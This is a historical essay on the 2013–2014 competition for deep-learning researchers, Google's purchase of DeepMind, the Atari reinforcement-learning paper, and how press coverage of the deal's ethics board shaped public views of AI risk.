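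By 2016 more academics were joining technology companies, but *The Economist*'s *Million-Dollar Babies*, published that year, found no reliable statistics on how many. It gave several indications instead. Uber had recruited 40 of the 140 staff of a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University in one year. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, said companies were trying to hire his students before they graduated. Attendance at NIPS had reached 3,800 in 2015, three times the 2010 figure. The share of deep-learning papers with at least one corporate author had also risen sharply.

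None of these shows how many people left universities. Uber's raid was in robotics and was exceptional enough to make headlines. Conference attendance rises when a subject becomes popular, regardless of who employs the attendees. A paper counts as corporate if at least one author has a company affiliation, so LeCun's papers with his NYU students could raise the corporate share even though he still taught there. The Economist also cited an estimate by the data firm Quid that large technology companies had spent $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010. That sum excluded research and hiring.

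### What the companies said they wanted

When executives explained this spending, they talked about products that people already used.

| Company | Uses it named or had begun | Results by 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Choosing updates for the news feed, recognising faces in photographs, answering users' questions | A face-recognition system that Zuckerberg called the best ever |
| Google | Voice search, photo search, maps, self-driving cars | Far fewer errors in voice recognition |
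| Baidu | Voice and image search, translation, matching advertisements to users | A quarter fewer errors in speech recognition, higher advertising revenue |
| Microsoft | Translating speech as people talk | A working system from English to Mandarin Chinese |

Baidu openly listed advertising among its uses for AI. *Get smart* (San Jose Mercury News, 2014) pointed out that Facebook and Google tended not to highlight this use, although both earned most of their money from advertising. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2013 that AI would help make sense of everything people shared on Facebook, so that the company could answer their questions about the world. But Whit Andrews, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the Mercury News that internet companies wanted to build personal assistants because they had run out of ways to improve keyword search boxes.

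The press began to call the competition an arms race. On 5 February 2014, Fortune's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* listed Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook among Google's rivals. The Mercury News used the phrase in the opening line of an article on 6 May, and later that month described Ng's move to Baidu as a new front. The writers meant a contest for staff and customers. *Get smart* mentioned only one danger, in comments from Abdel-Rahman Mohamed, a speech researcher at Toronto. He granted that the idea of a machine knowing a person's habits could be frightening, and said companies had to consider ethics and privacy.

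The scientists described larger aims. LeCun, whom Facebook had just hired, told Ball that he wanted to create intelligent machines and understand human intelligence, and that companies such as Facebook and Google wanted really intelligent machines to help their users. Lawrence wrote in The Conversation that Facebook was aiming at "full-scale artificial intelligence, something that could compete with a human". But LeCun told Ball that the solutions were still far away. He said earlier generations of AI researchers had repeatedly thought they had found the answer, only to discover that they were driving in fog towards a brick wall. People who took their view of AI from LeCun would have expected useful products soon and human-level machines much later, if at all.

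At least one journalist drew a more worrying conclusion from the money. At the end of January 2014, days after news broke that Google had bought DeepMind, MIT Technology Review argued in an article on the market for researchers that large companies would not spend so heavily unless they expected AI to give them a powerful edge. The magazine suggested it might be time to ask what the first company to possess a true AI would do with the power. The spending explanation relies on the same inference, which the magazine made within a year of the first purchase. However, the concern was about a company having too much power, and the article did not mention AI risk. The magazine also put the question to Bengio, who told readers not to worry. He said companies wanted machine learning for particular tasks and their efforts were "on the way towards AI, but still far from it".

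## Google's purchase of DeepMind, 2013 to January 2014

Google, Facebook and Baidu mostly wanted deep learning for products they already had. DeepMind had no products, and its founders wanted to build AGI. Google confirmed on 26 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind. The lowest price reported that day, $400 million, was nine times what Google had paid for Hinton's company. Unlike the price of that earlier sale, this one was published, and the DeepMind sale also involved founders and investors who already worried about AI risk.

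### The founders and their investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. At about 13, Hassabis was the world's second-best chess player of his age. A few years later he programmed Theme Park, a computer game that sold over five million copies. After Cambridge he started a games company, Elixir, which failed because he demanded too much of its engineers, and then he trained as a neuroscientist. Legg had worked on the mathematical theory of universal learning machines, programs that could in principle learn any task. Suleyman was an entrepreneur. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby tells the company's story in *The Infinity Machine* (2026) and in a talk for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. The book draws on more than 30 hours of conversation with Hassabis and on interviews with rivals and critics, including Suleyman,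 who has since become estranged from Hassabis.

DeepMind's founders knew the arguments about AI risk before they had any money. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article based on more than 80 interviews, reports that all three had a connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher at the Singularity Institute, and that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and Thiel met at a Singularity conference in San Francisco. In both versions, Hassabis won Thiel's attention by talking about chess, which Thiel also played, and then pitched the company. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. Mallaby says they paid $2 million for half the company, which would have valued it at $4 million.

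Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the Cambridge centre for existential risk, also invested. Several of the people who most feared advanced AI were therefore helping to fund a laboratory trying to build it. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction, because the goal was to reduce the dangers without giving up the benefits. The founders believed that understanding the risks put them in a good position to protect the world.

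By January 2014 DeepMind had raised more than $50 million, but raising money had become harder. Thiel's partners asked what the product was, and Hassabis replied that he was working on the biggest invention in history. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" bizarre for 2012, but it is less strange if Thiel had heard how much Google and Baidu were willing to pay for Hinton that December.

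### Musk's lunch with Hassabis

Thiel's firm had also invested in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Musk met Hassabis at a conference the firm organised in 2012. Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory, where Musk explained over lunch that he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity would survive a catastrophe on Earth. Hassabis suggested that AI might be such a catastrophe, and that superintelligent machines could follow the settlers to Mars. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, writes that Musk was silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind.

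The accounts agree closely on the conversation but less on Musk's motive. Isaacson says he invested to monitor what DeepMind was doing, and Metz and colleagues say he wanted to be closer to the creation of the technology. Mallaby says Musk was competitive and wanted to build AI himself. He could have had all of these motives.

This is good evidence for the access explanation, at least in Musk's case. He took up the worry in 2012, before Google had bought any deep-learning company and before DeepMind had published its best-known result. No demonstration or price appears in any of the accounts. He heard a short argument from someone who was trying to build the machine in question, and he could buy a share of the company to learn more. The accounts rest on what the two men remembered years later, and both may have polished the story. The investment is firmer evidence, though he could have made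 it without being worried.

A few weeks after the lunch, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's chief executive and an old friend. According to Isaacson, Musk kept raising the dangers of AI with Page, who dismissed them. Page soon knew DeepMind at least as well as Musk did, and he wanted Google to buy it.

### How a network learned to play Atari games

DeepMind's best-known result before the sale was a program that learned to play old video games. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards without being shown correct answers. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, Bengio compared this to getting a test grade with no explanation of what was wrong. The reward may also arrive long after the action that earned it.

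*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013) described applying the method to seven Atari 2600 games. The program received the screen image, changes in the score, a signal when a game ended and a list of possible actions, but no information about the rules or which shape was the ball.

To choose an action, the program needs to estimate how many points each one will eventually bring. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for a little less. If each step of delay took 1% off a reward, for example, a point 100 steps away would count as 0.37 of a point now. The correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

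Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount for one step of delay, and E is the average over everything that might happen next. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

DeepMind used a convolutional network that took in recent screen images and estimated Q for each possible action. In training, the program compared the estimate for the action it had taken with r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which should be slightly more accurate because it includes a reward the program has received. The program then changed the network's weights to reduce the difference, much as in training an image-recognition network. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the network can first learn that a ball about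 to hit a brick is valuable. Later it can learn the value of putting the paddle where the ball will land, because that leads to the ball hitting a brick.

This approach had a known problem. The program corrects its estimates using other estimates from the same network, so errors can compound until the estimates grow without limit. About 20 years earlier, the program TD-Gammon had learned to play backgammon better than any human, but similar attempts at chess, Go and checkers had gone less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Most later work in reinforcement learning used simpler formulas with better guarantees of stability instead of neural networks.

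DeepMind's main remedy was experience replay, an idea from the early 1990s. The program stored its last million frames of experience and trained on random batches of 32. Successive frames of a game are almost identical, so training on them in order teaches the network little. It can also leave the program stuck in its current behavior, because a program that tends to move left will train mostly on frames from the left side of the screen. Random samples from a long memory reduce both problems. Mnih and colleagues had no proof that the method would always be stable, but the estimates did not grow without limit in any of their experiments.

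The network was small, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units before the outputs, while the ImageNet winner had eight layers. The program shrank each image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gave the network the last four images together, which let it detect movement. At first the program chose every action at random, and the share of random actions fell to 10% over the first million frames. It trained on 10 million frames for each game, which is at least 46 hours of play at normal speed.

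| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning method | DeepMind's network | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The network's average score beat the human expert's on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Mnih and colleagues call its performance on Beam Rider close to human, though it scored only 55% as much as the expert there and 6% as much on Seaquest. They attribute the poor results on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the long-term strategies those games require. Another possible cause is that they counted every gain in score as 1 during training, however large, so the network could not learn to prefer the more valuable targets.

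The human scores came from one expert after about two hours with each game, so they don't mark the limit of human play. The comparison with earlier programs is stronger. DeepMind's network beat the other learning methods on all seven games, even though those methods had help telling objects apart by colour. DeepMind claimed a record on only six, because a program that evolved its strategies had a higher top score on Space Invaders.

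The method's generality mattered more than its scores. DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game, except that in Space Invaders the program looked at every third frame instead of every fourth, because otherwise it could not see the blinking lasers. Each game still needed its own trained network, so one trained on Pong could not play Breakout. But the learning method was general, and the company had said it was trying to build such a method.

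Specialists disagreed about how large a step this was. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes going directly from pixels to actions as a major achievement and notes that by 2020 researchers had reported success on 57 Atari games. At the time, the machine-learning researcher Braun called the Pong demonstration impressive but close to what others had already published (*What is going on with DeepMind and Google?*). He thought it a long shot to say that DeepMind was closer than anyone else to "solving AI". Because the textbook was written with hindsight, Braun's view is the better guide to what a well-informed outsider would have believed in January 2014.

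### The rival offers

It is unclear when the negotiations started. Three people told Metz and colleagues that Google and Facebook were both trying to acquire DeepMind by the end of 2012, while the trade site Portada dated Facebook's talks to 2013. Both accounts could be true if the companies first approached DeepMind in 2012 and serious talks followed the next year. Page could have been interested by then, since Musk had already told him about DeepMind. According to the LessWrong review, Musk bragged to Page about his investment, which may have helped prompt Google to buy the company.

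Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Metz and colleagues say that Hinton's auction changed his mind. DeepMind had bid in the auction but soon dropped out, so Hassabis knew that a start-up could not outbid the large companies for researchers. He also disliked how much time he spent raising money.

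The same article, citing documents, gives a different account of that auction from Metz's earlier one. It says that Microsoft dropped out when the price passed $30 million, returned at $37 million and then left for good. In Metz's earlier account, Microsoft left at about $22 million. If the later version is right, Google would have had to pay about $37 million even without Baidu, so Baidu's bidding raised the price much less than the earlier figures suggest.

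Page saw a demonstration of the Atari program and wanted to buy DeepMind. His father had been an academic who worked on early AI, which Mallaby thinks made Google keener. Hassabis then went to see Zuckerberg, mainly to have a second potential buyer and make Google move faster. Over dinner at his house in California, Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about AI and promised to make it central to Facebook. Hassabis tested him by praising augmented reality and 3-D printing, and Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI was more important than the other technologies.

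Facebook's offer was reportedly higher than Google's, and Fortune also says that Hassabis turned down more money from Zuckerberg. Metz and colleagues write more specifically that Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout, which is different from a higher price for the company. They also give another reason for the refusal, which is that Zuckerberg would not agree to the founders' demands that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Braun had heard from people at the December conference that the talks had led nowhere, and guessed that Facebook wanted a few of the researchers and not the company.

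All of these reasons may have played a part. The dinner story, though, probably comes from Hassabis, and it makes him look perceptive and Zuckerberg look shallow. The disagreement over conditions is a more believable reason for turning down money, because Google did accept an ethics board.

Musk's attempt came last. Isaacson reports that Musk heard about Google's plan at the end of 2013 and was dismayed. He and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise enough money to stop the sale. During a party in Los Angeles, they went into an upstairs closet and talked to Hassabis on Skype for an hour. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. Mallaby describes this as an attempt to buy DeepMind, which the LessWrong review dates to early 2014. Metz and colleagues do not mention a bid by Musk. A plan to block Google by finding other money for DeepMind could fairly be called an attempt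 to stop the sale or an attempt to buy the company. It is unclear whether Musk made a firm offer, and none of the accounts gives a sum.

The accounts also differ on how worried Musk was about Page by the time of the sale. Isaacson places their quarrel over AI at Musk's birthday party in 2013, before the sale, while Metz and colleagues place it in July 2015.

Hassabis turned Musk down because Musk had no serious computing power. Google did, and *Book review* treats this as the main reason for Hassabis's choice. The Atari experiments had not needed Google's machines, since 50,000 weight updates took about half an hour of training, but Hassabis must have expected later systems to need far more computing power. That expectation follows from the ImageNet result, and it put any ambitious laboratory under pressure to find a very rich owner.

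### The reported prices

Google would not give a price. The technology site Re/code broke the news on Sunday 26 January and put the price at $400 million, but did not say where it got the figure, according to a Reuters report carried by Rediff, *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014). That evening in California, The Information reported more than $500 million. By Monday the news agency AFP gave a range of $400 million to $500 million in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). The Guardian's headline the same day said £400 million, according to a list of press coverage by CBMM (2014), an MIT research centre that had DeepMind as an industrial partner.

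Later accounts put the price at the higher end. Metz and colleagues say Google offered $650 million, and *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, Knowles's (2026) review of Mallaby's book, gives the same price. Mallaby said £400 million, or $658 million. These three are the same figure, rounded differently or converted at slightly different rates. Re/code's $400 million may also have been this figure with the wrong currency sign, though nobody has shown this.

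Bengio estimated that DeepMind had about 50 staff, about a dozen of them experts in deep learning. Dividing the price by each number gives the following.

| Price | Reported by | Per employee | Per deep-learning expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Re/code, 26 January 2014 | $8 million | $33 million |
| Over $500 million | The Information, 26 January 2014 | Over $10 million | Over $42 million |
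| £400 million ($658 million) | The Guardian, 27 January 2014; Mallaby, 2026 | $13 million | $55 million |
| $650 million | Metz and colleagues, 2023; Knowles, 2026 | $13 million | $54 million |

The number of staff is uncertain too. Re/code reported about 50, but Portada gave both 50 and 75 in the same article. With 75 employees, a price of $650 million comes to about $8.7 million per employee.

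Google had paid an average of $14.7 million per person for Hinton's company. DeepMind therefore cost less per employee at every reported price, but between two and four times as much per deep-learning expert. The second comparison wrongly treats everyone else at DeepMind as worth nothing to Google. Braun counted all 50 people at DeepMind as having mastered the technology, and thought that perhaps a few hundred such people existed in the world. His first reaction to a price of about $500 million was "What The F...", but this reasoning led him to think it was probably justified.

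A company's price per head is what the buyer would pay for the whole group, including its software, its plans and the right to keep it from Facebook, divided by the number of people. It is not what a typical researcher received. According to Knowles, Hassabis alone made $136 million from the sale, 21% of $650 million, and investors such as Thiel and Musk also had shares.

The purchase was still fairly small for Google. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* compared it with the $3.2 billion Google had just agreed to pay for Nest, a maker of smart thermostats, and put Google's available money at $56.5 billion. Even $650 million was little more than 1% of that. Google could sensibly have bought DeepMind even if it thought AGI very unlikely, because a small chance of owning AGI would have been worth a great deal and the researchers were useful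 anyway.

### What outsiders could know on 26 January

DeepMind's website that Sunday had only one page. It described "a cutting edge artificial intelligence company" that combined machine learning and neuroscience to build "general-purpose learning algorithms", with first uses in simulations, e-commerce and games. Engadget's *Google reportedly buying artificial intelligence startup for $400 million* (2014) relied on this page to explain what the company did. SiliconANGLE's *Google gets smarter, acquires AI firm DeepMind for $400M* (2014) repeated that it specialised in algorithms for games and e-commerce, and called the price fairly steep for a young company that had made few headlines. Reporters also disagreed about when it had started. Reuters said 2012, Daily Research News' *Google Buys AI Start-Up DeepMind* (2014) said 2011, and others called it two or three years old.

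The buyers knew much more. Page had seen the Atari program at work, and he led the purchase himself, according to sources in a Re/code report quoted in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014). Zuckerberg had talked to Hassabis over dinner. Both men also knew about the founders' conditions and could tell that DeepMind wanted to build AGI. The phrase "general-purpose learning algorithms" would have suggested that goal only to readers who already knew the field.

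Some of the private information leaked, however. The Information reported that Google had beaten Facebook and had agreed to an ethics board. Daily Research News named Tallinn, Thiel's Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures as investors, but not Musk. It described Tallinn only as a developer of Skype, though readers who remembered the stories about Cambridge's new centre could have recognised him as one of its founders.

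Mnih and colleagues had published their paper in December, with the full method and scores, and DeepMind had shown a program playing Pong at the workshop Zuckerberg attended. Braun still had to ask around about the company. He had heard of it only because someone had once asked him what it was doing, since it seemed to have a lot of money. He and several others spent a day and a half on Twitter working out who worked there and what they had done.

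Page may have seen experiments that DeepMind had not published, but the known accounts mention only the Atari games. If that was all, the buyers' advantage was that they saw the result early and could question the people behind it. A specialist could have read about the same result before the sale, and it had caused no public alarm. Most people outside the field learned of DeepMind from reports of its price, and of the ethics board within hours.

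## Press reaction to the DeepMind sale and its ethics board, early 2014

The Information published its story about DeepMind on the evening of Sunday 26 January 2014, California time. It reported a price and, citing two unnamed people familiar with the deal, said that Google had agreed to create an ethics board to make sure nobody abused the technology. DeepMind had pushed for the board, which would write rules for how Google could use DeepMind's work. Nobody outside knew who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

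On Monday a Google spokeswoman confirmed the purchase and declined to comment further, as AFP reported in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. Journalists had a large price and a safety condition that neither company would explain, and some looked up what DeepMind's founders had said before.

### Shane Legg's 2011 interview

In 2011 Alexander Kruel had emailed AI researchers questions to find out how seriously they took AI risk, and published the answers on LessWrong. Legg, by then one of DeepMind's founders, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

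Kruel also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg replied that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that it mattered a great deal whether this happened within a year of human-level AI or within a million years. He put the chance of it happening within a year at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

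He wanted much more money spent on reducing the risk, but he thought culture was a bigger obstacle than funding. He expected serious study of the subject to stay on the fringe until progress in AI convinced people that human-level machines could arrive in their lifetimes. This is roughly what the results explanation predicts.

On 29 January, Bianca Bosker (2014) described the interview to Huffington Post readers in *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction*. She quoted Legg's remark about eventual extinction and called it a prediction "more befitting a ranting survivalist than an award-winning computer scientist". Without the sentences that followed it in the interview, the remark sounds like a forecast of what AI will soon do. Bosker had independently confirmed that Google had agreed to the board, and wrote that this condition added gravity and "a dose of reality"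 to Legg's warning.

Other writers also drew on the interview. A day before Bosker's article, *Google & DeepMind*, a post on a Harvard University blog, quoted Legg's fear that companies or governments might "secretly panic" about AI and start an arms race. The post also claimed that he expected human-level machines by 2013, a year that had already passed. A New York Times blog cited the interview, and *Don’t be evil, genius*, an article in The Economist, reported that Legg considered AI running amok the century's biggest threat to human existence.

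Legg's answers had been online for more than two years by the time of the sale. Reporters had not turned to them after the Atari paper of December 2013, but they did within two days of the sale, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was still months from publication. Few events in these years make it so easy to tell the explanations apart, because Legg's words had stayed the same and the main change was that Google was buying his company. The episode is good evidence that the purchase drew more attention to AI risk, but weaker evidence that it made the risk more credible. Bosker did treat the warning as more real after the deal, but she gave the ethics board as her reason and mentioned the price only in passing.

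Because of the purchase, the public also heard from Legg rather than the many other researchers Kruel had interviewed. Most of those others apparently found it implausible that human-level AI would cause extinction, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Twenty gave full estimates of when such AI would arrive, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2035, seven years later than Legg's. Reporters could have used the whole set of interviews to describe expert opinion, but they quoted Legg because they were writing about what Google had bought, so readers saw a minority opinion presented as the view of the company Google had chosen.

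### Robots, jokes and doubts

Most of the coverage was less dramatic than Bosker's. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* carried the subheading "So we're good! Nothing to worry about here. Move along." The magazine said it had no idea what the board would do and that DeepMind, which worked on games and e-commerce, did not seem particularly sinister, but it still thought human oversight was a good idea as people handed more decisions to machines. The Economist noted that Hassabis had worked on a video game called Evil Genius and was now holding Google to its motto, "Don't be evil". In the satire *Be Evil?*, intelligent machines praised the purchase as "eminently rational" and looked forward to software that could work out a morality beyond human understanding.

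Google's recent robotics purchases encouraged this kind of writing. The company had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013 alone, including Boston Dynamics, which had contracts with the American military. The Christian Science Monitor counted DeepMind as another robotics purchase and asked whether a robot revolution was coming. A reader could therefore have been frightened by the idea of Google owning military robots without concluding anything from DeepMind's price.

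Re/code then learned that DeepMind's staff would work on search with Jeff Dean and would not report to Andy Rubin, who ran the robotics projects. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Dreams Are For Search, Not Robotics* concluded that the ethics board had better take privacy seriously. An unnamed machine-learning researcher told Re/code that the board smacked of "self-aggrandizement" and that the field was a very long way from needing to worry about the ethics of AI.

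Even specialists in AI risk talked about near-term dangers. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute welcomed the board on BBC radio, but the press quoted his remarks about lost jobs, mass surveillance and drones. Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London, also approved of the board and spoke of short-term issues. An article on the San Francisco Chronicle's website raised similar concerns. In *As artificial intelligence grows, so do ethical concerns* (2014), the blogger SelfAwarePatterns was relieved that the article was about how people might use AI rather than about machines revolting, a danger the blogger considered largely imaginary.

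Patrick Lin and Evan Selinger (2014), both professional ethicists, gave the most careful assessment in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, published in Forbes the week after the sale. They asked what DeepMind was so worried about but did not claim to know. Few laws dealt directly with AI research, so they reasoned that demanding an ethics board might signal that DeepMind cared about more than avoiding lawsuits. They thought an internal board could see confidential work and influence managers, but outside advisers would be freer to criticise. They also noted reports that DeepMind had "insisted" on the board, which suggested that Google was reluctant and might treat it as window-dressing.

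Lin and Selinger called themselves natural sceptics and did not endorse any prediction about extinction. But they listed existential risk beside privacy as a subject the board might reasonably address, and said the news encouraged them in either case. Fourteen months earlier, most stories about Cambridge's new centre had mentioned the Terminator films. The ethics board gave AI risk a small gain in credibility by prompting two ethicists to write about it calmly in a business magazine.

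### Reactions at MIRI and on LessWrong

Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the purchase the big AI news of the month in his newsletter. He described the ethics board as "rumored" and recommended the Forbes article as the best coverage. He added that Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and was far from the only person at DeepMind who cared about safety.

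LessWrong's members disagreed about whether the sale was good news. One asked whether somebody had "had a polite word" with Google about not killing all humans by accident. Another hoped Google would put DeepMind's programmers to work on smart cars, which would delay dangerous AI. Someone who had been in contact with DeepMind's circle recalled that the company was considering an ethics board before Google became involved, and that researchers at Oxford had already spoken to it about safety standards. Another member thought Legg and Tallinn had used the sale to bring the discussion to Google's leadership. If so, the sale helped spread concern through private contact, as the access explanation predicts, and the public would have seen little of it.

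One member who doubted MIRI's arguments suggested that Google send its brightest people to talk to the institute for two weeks and report on whether it deserved attention. He said that if a group of independent, first-rate people accepted MIRI's position, he would think it quite likely that he had misunderstood it. A critic replied that this was like asking the physicists at CERN to spend two weeks with an amateur who thinks their collider will create a black hole. Both knew the arguments well but still wanted to know what highly regarded people thought of them. Google's purchase did not show whether its own researchers agreed with Legg, so it could not settle the matter for either of them.

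### From price to power

MIT Technology Review came close to treating the price as a warning when it inferred from the spending that companies expected "a powerful edge" from AI. The full argument has three premises.

1. Well-informed companies paid heavily for deep-learning researchers.
2. They would do this only if they expected a large return.
3. Only very powerful AI could bring such a return.

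It follows that well-informed companies expected very powerful AI, and an outsider who trusts their judgement should expect it too.

The buyers were well informed but could still have made a mistake. Page had seen the Atari program at work, and Hinton and Dean were at Google to advise him. When several companies bid for something of uncertain value, the one that overestimates it most tends to win, which economists call the winner's curse. This problem may be smaller here, since Facebook reportedly offered more than Google. Google's record is a better reason for caution. Greg Sterling pointed out in *DeepMind Buy Another Google “Moonshot” Of Sorts* that Google made many bets it could afford to lose, and that many of the companies it had bought had failed.

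DeepMind was expensive for a company with 50 or 75 people and no product, but cheap compared with other deals from those months, such as Facebook's agreement to buy the messaging service WhatsApp less than four weeks later.

| Sum | Amount | Compared with DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2014 | $650 million | 1 |
| Nest, January 2014 | $3.2 billion | 5 times |
| WhatsApp, February 2014 | $19 billion | 29 times |
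| Google's revenue in 2013 | about $60 billion | 92 times |

Google's revenue equalled the price it paid for DeepMind about every four days. Nest was Google's largest purchase of a private company until then, according to the Financial Times (2014). People understood that Facebook bought WhatsApp to gain hundreds of millions of users and keep them away from its rivals, and they did not take the price as evidence that messaging would transform civilisation. Sterling, who wrote professionally about search engines, saw the DeepMind purchase in similar commercial terms and called it "smart and not that expensive, all things considered".

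The claim that only very powerful AI could repay the money is the weakest part of the argument. A purchase makes sense if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success is at least as large as the price. Outsiders can't work out either the chance or the value from the price alone. Google could have paid $650 million for a certain gain of $650 million from better products, or for a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining $650 billion from AGI.

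Even a small improvement in search and advertising, the certain gain from buying DeepMind, could have repaid Google. Raising its revenue by a quarter of one percent would have brought in $150 million a year, enough to cover the price in a little over four years if the improvement cost nothing to run. The Economist noted that Google's search engine and ad placement already ran on machine learning, as did its self-driving cars, robots and Nest thermostats. Fortune attributed the purchase to Google's wish to predict what people wanted before they asked, such as hockey scores or new boots.

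Bengio had objected to the same inference when he told MIT Technology Review that companies wanted machine learning for particular tasks. He thought Google had bought DeepMind mainly for its many deep-learning experts. He was right that ordinary products could explain the purchase. But the magazine had used "edge" to mean both an advantage over other companies and power over people in general, and his answer dealt only with what companies wanted at the time. They could want better photo search and still help to build something much more powerful. Bengio later changed his mind about the danger and wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

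The price Google paid for DeepMind was weak evidence of what Google expected. Suppose an outsider gave a 10% chance that Google's leaders were seriously pursuing AGI. Suppose also that leaders pursuing AGI would have had a 90% chance of paying that price, and leaders who only wanted better products a 60% chance. The purchase is then 1.5 times as likely if the leaders were pursuing AGI, so the outsider's estimate should rise from 10% to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible set gives a small change, because both kinds of buyer had good reasons to pay.

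Larry Wasserman, a professor of statistics at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 2012 that Legg had told him DeepMind wanted to build a system that thinks. He admitted that the idea had "sounded crazy" to him until Legg told him which billionaires were backing it. Slashdot's *Google Buys UK AI Startup Deep Mind* (2014) repeated the passage after the sale. Wasserman may have been half joking, but taken at face value, his remark shows that a list of investors could make AGI sound less crazy even to someone able to judge the research. The remark concerns whether AGI was possible, not whether it was dangerous, and the money came from private investors more than a year before Google's purchase.

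### What the safety condition told outsiders

Economists call a signal costly when sending it requires a sacrifice that an insincere person would not make. Anyone can say that AI is dangerous, but a founder who turns down a higher offer to get safety oversight shows that he values the oversight at no less than the difference between the offers, provided they are otherwise alike.

Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind, later told The Guardian for *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that, to the best of his knowledge, Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms", and DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. He added that he had not known the details of the negotiations. Hassabis also wanted Google's computers and doubted Zuckerberg's understanding of AI, so nobody can say how much money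 DeepMind gave up for the sake of the board.

Readers in January 2014 had heard that Facebook was interested, but Tallinn's account would not appear for another three years. Even so, the demand for a board was better evidence than the price that DeepMind's founders took the risks of AI seriously. A buyer might pay a high price just to get good engineers, but a seller has few commercial reasons to ask for limits on how the buyer may use its purchase, since asking could lower the price or end the talks. The founders also knew their own work better than any outsider did.

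The researcher who spoke to Re/code had a good objection. A company that asks for an ethics board implies that its technology is powerful enough to need one, which flatters the company and might even raise its price. Any company could make that boast, whether or not it was true. But if DeepMind had wanted to impress the public, it would probably have announced the board. Instead the news leaked, though the two people who spoke to The Information may have wanted the story told. When Kruel asked Legg for a new interview after the sale, Legg replied that DeepMind was not talking to the media.

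Legg's history makes mere boasting less likely, because he had been talking about AGI and its risks when it brought him little credit. He told Time years later that he used to raise the subject to see how people would react, because many of them found such talk "completely bonkers". The demand for a board showed that he and his co-founders had meant what they said and that Google was willing to go along with it. But Legg had already called AI the century's greatest risk in 2011, before the ImageNet result and the Atari program, so the demand gave outsiders no sign that DeepMind had discovered something alarming since then.

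Journalists and campaigners found this persuasive. Late in 2014 MIT Technology Review called the board "one strong indicator" that Hassabis expected rapid progress towards a powerful new form of AI. The technology site 9to5Google quoted the passage and found it chilling that so many clever people were afraid of AI. Two years after the sale, *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to AI risk for newcomers, addressed the suspicion that the whole subject was science fiction. Its first evidence was that Google had paid $400 million for DeepMind, that DeepMind had made an ethics board a condition of the sale, and that Legg considered AI the number one risk of the century. The price showed newcomers that the fears at DeepMind came from people at a serious company. The FAQ then cited the opinions of famous scientists and executives.

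### What became of the board

Hassabis was still working on setting up Google's ethics board in late 2014. He laughed as he told MIT Technology Review that his researchers were only playing Atari games, but added that they were "on the first rungs of the ladder".

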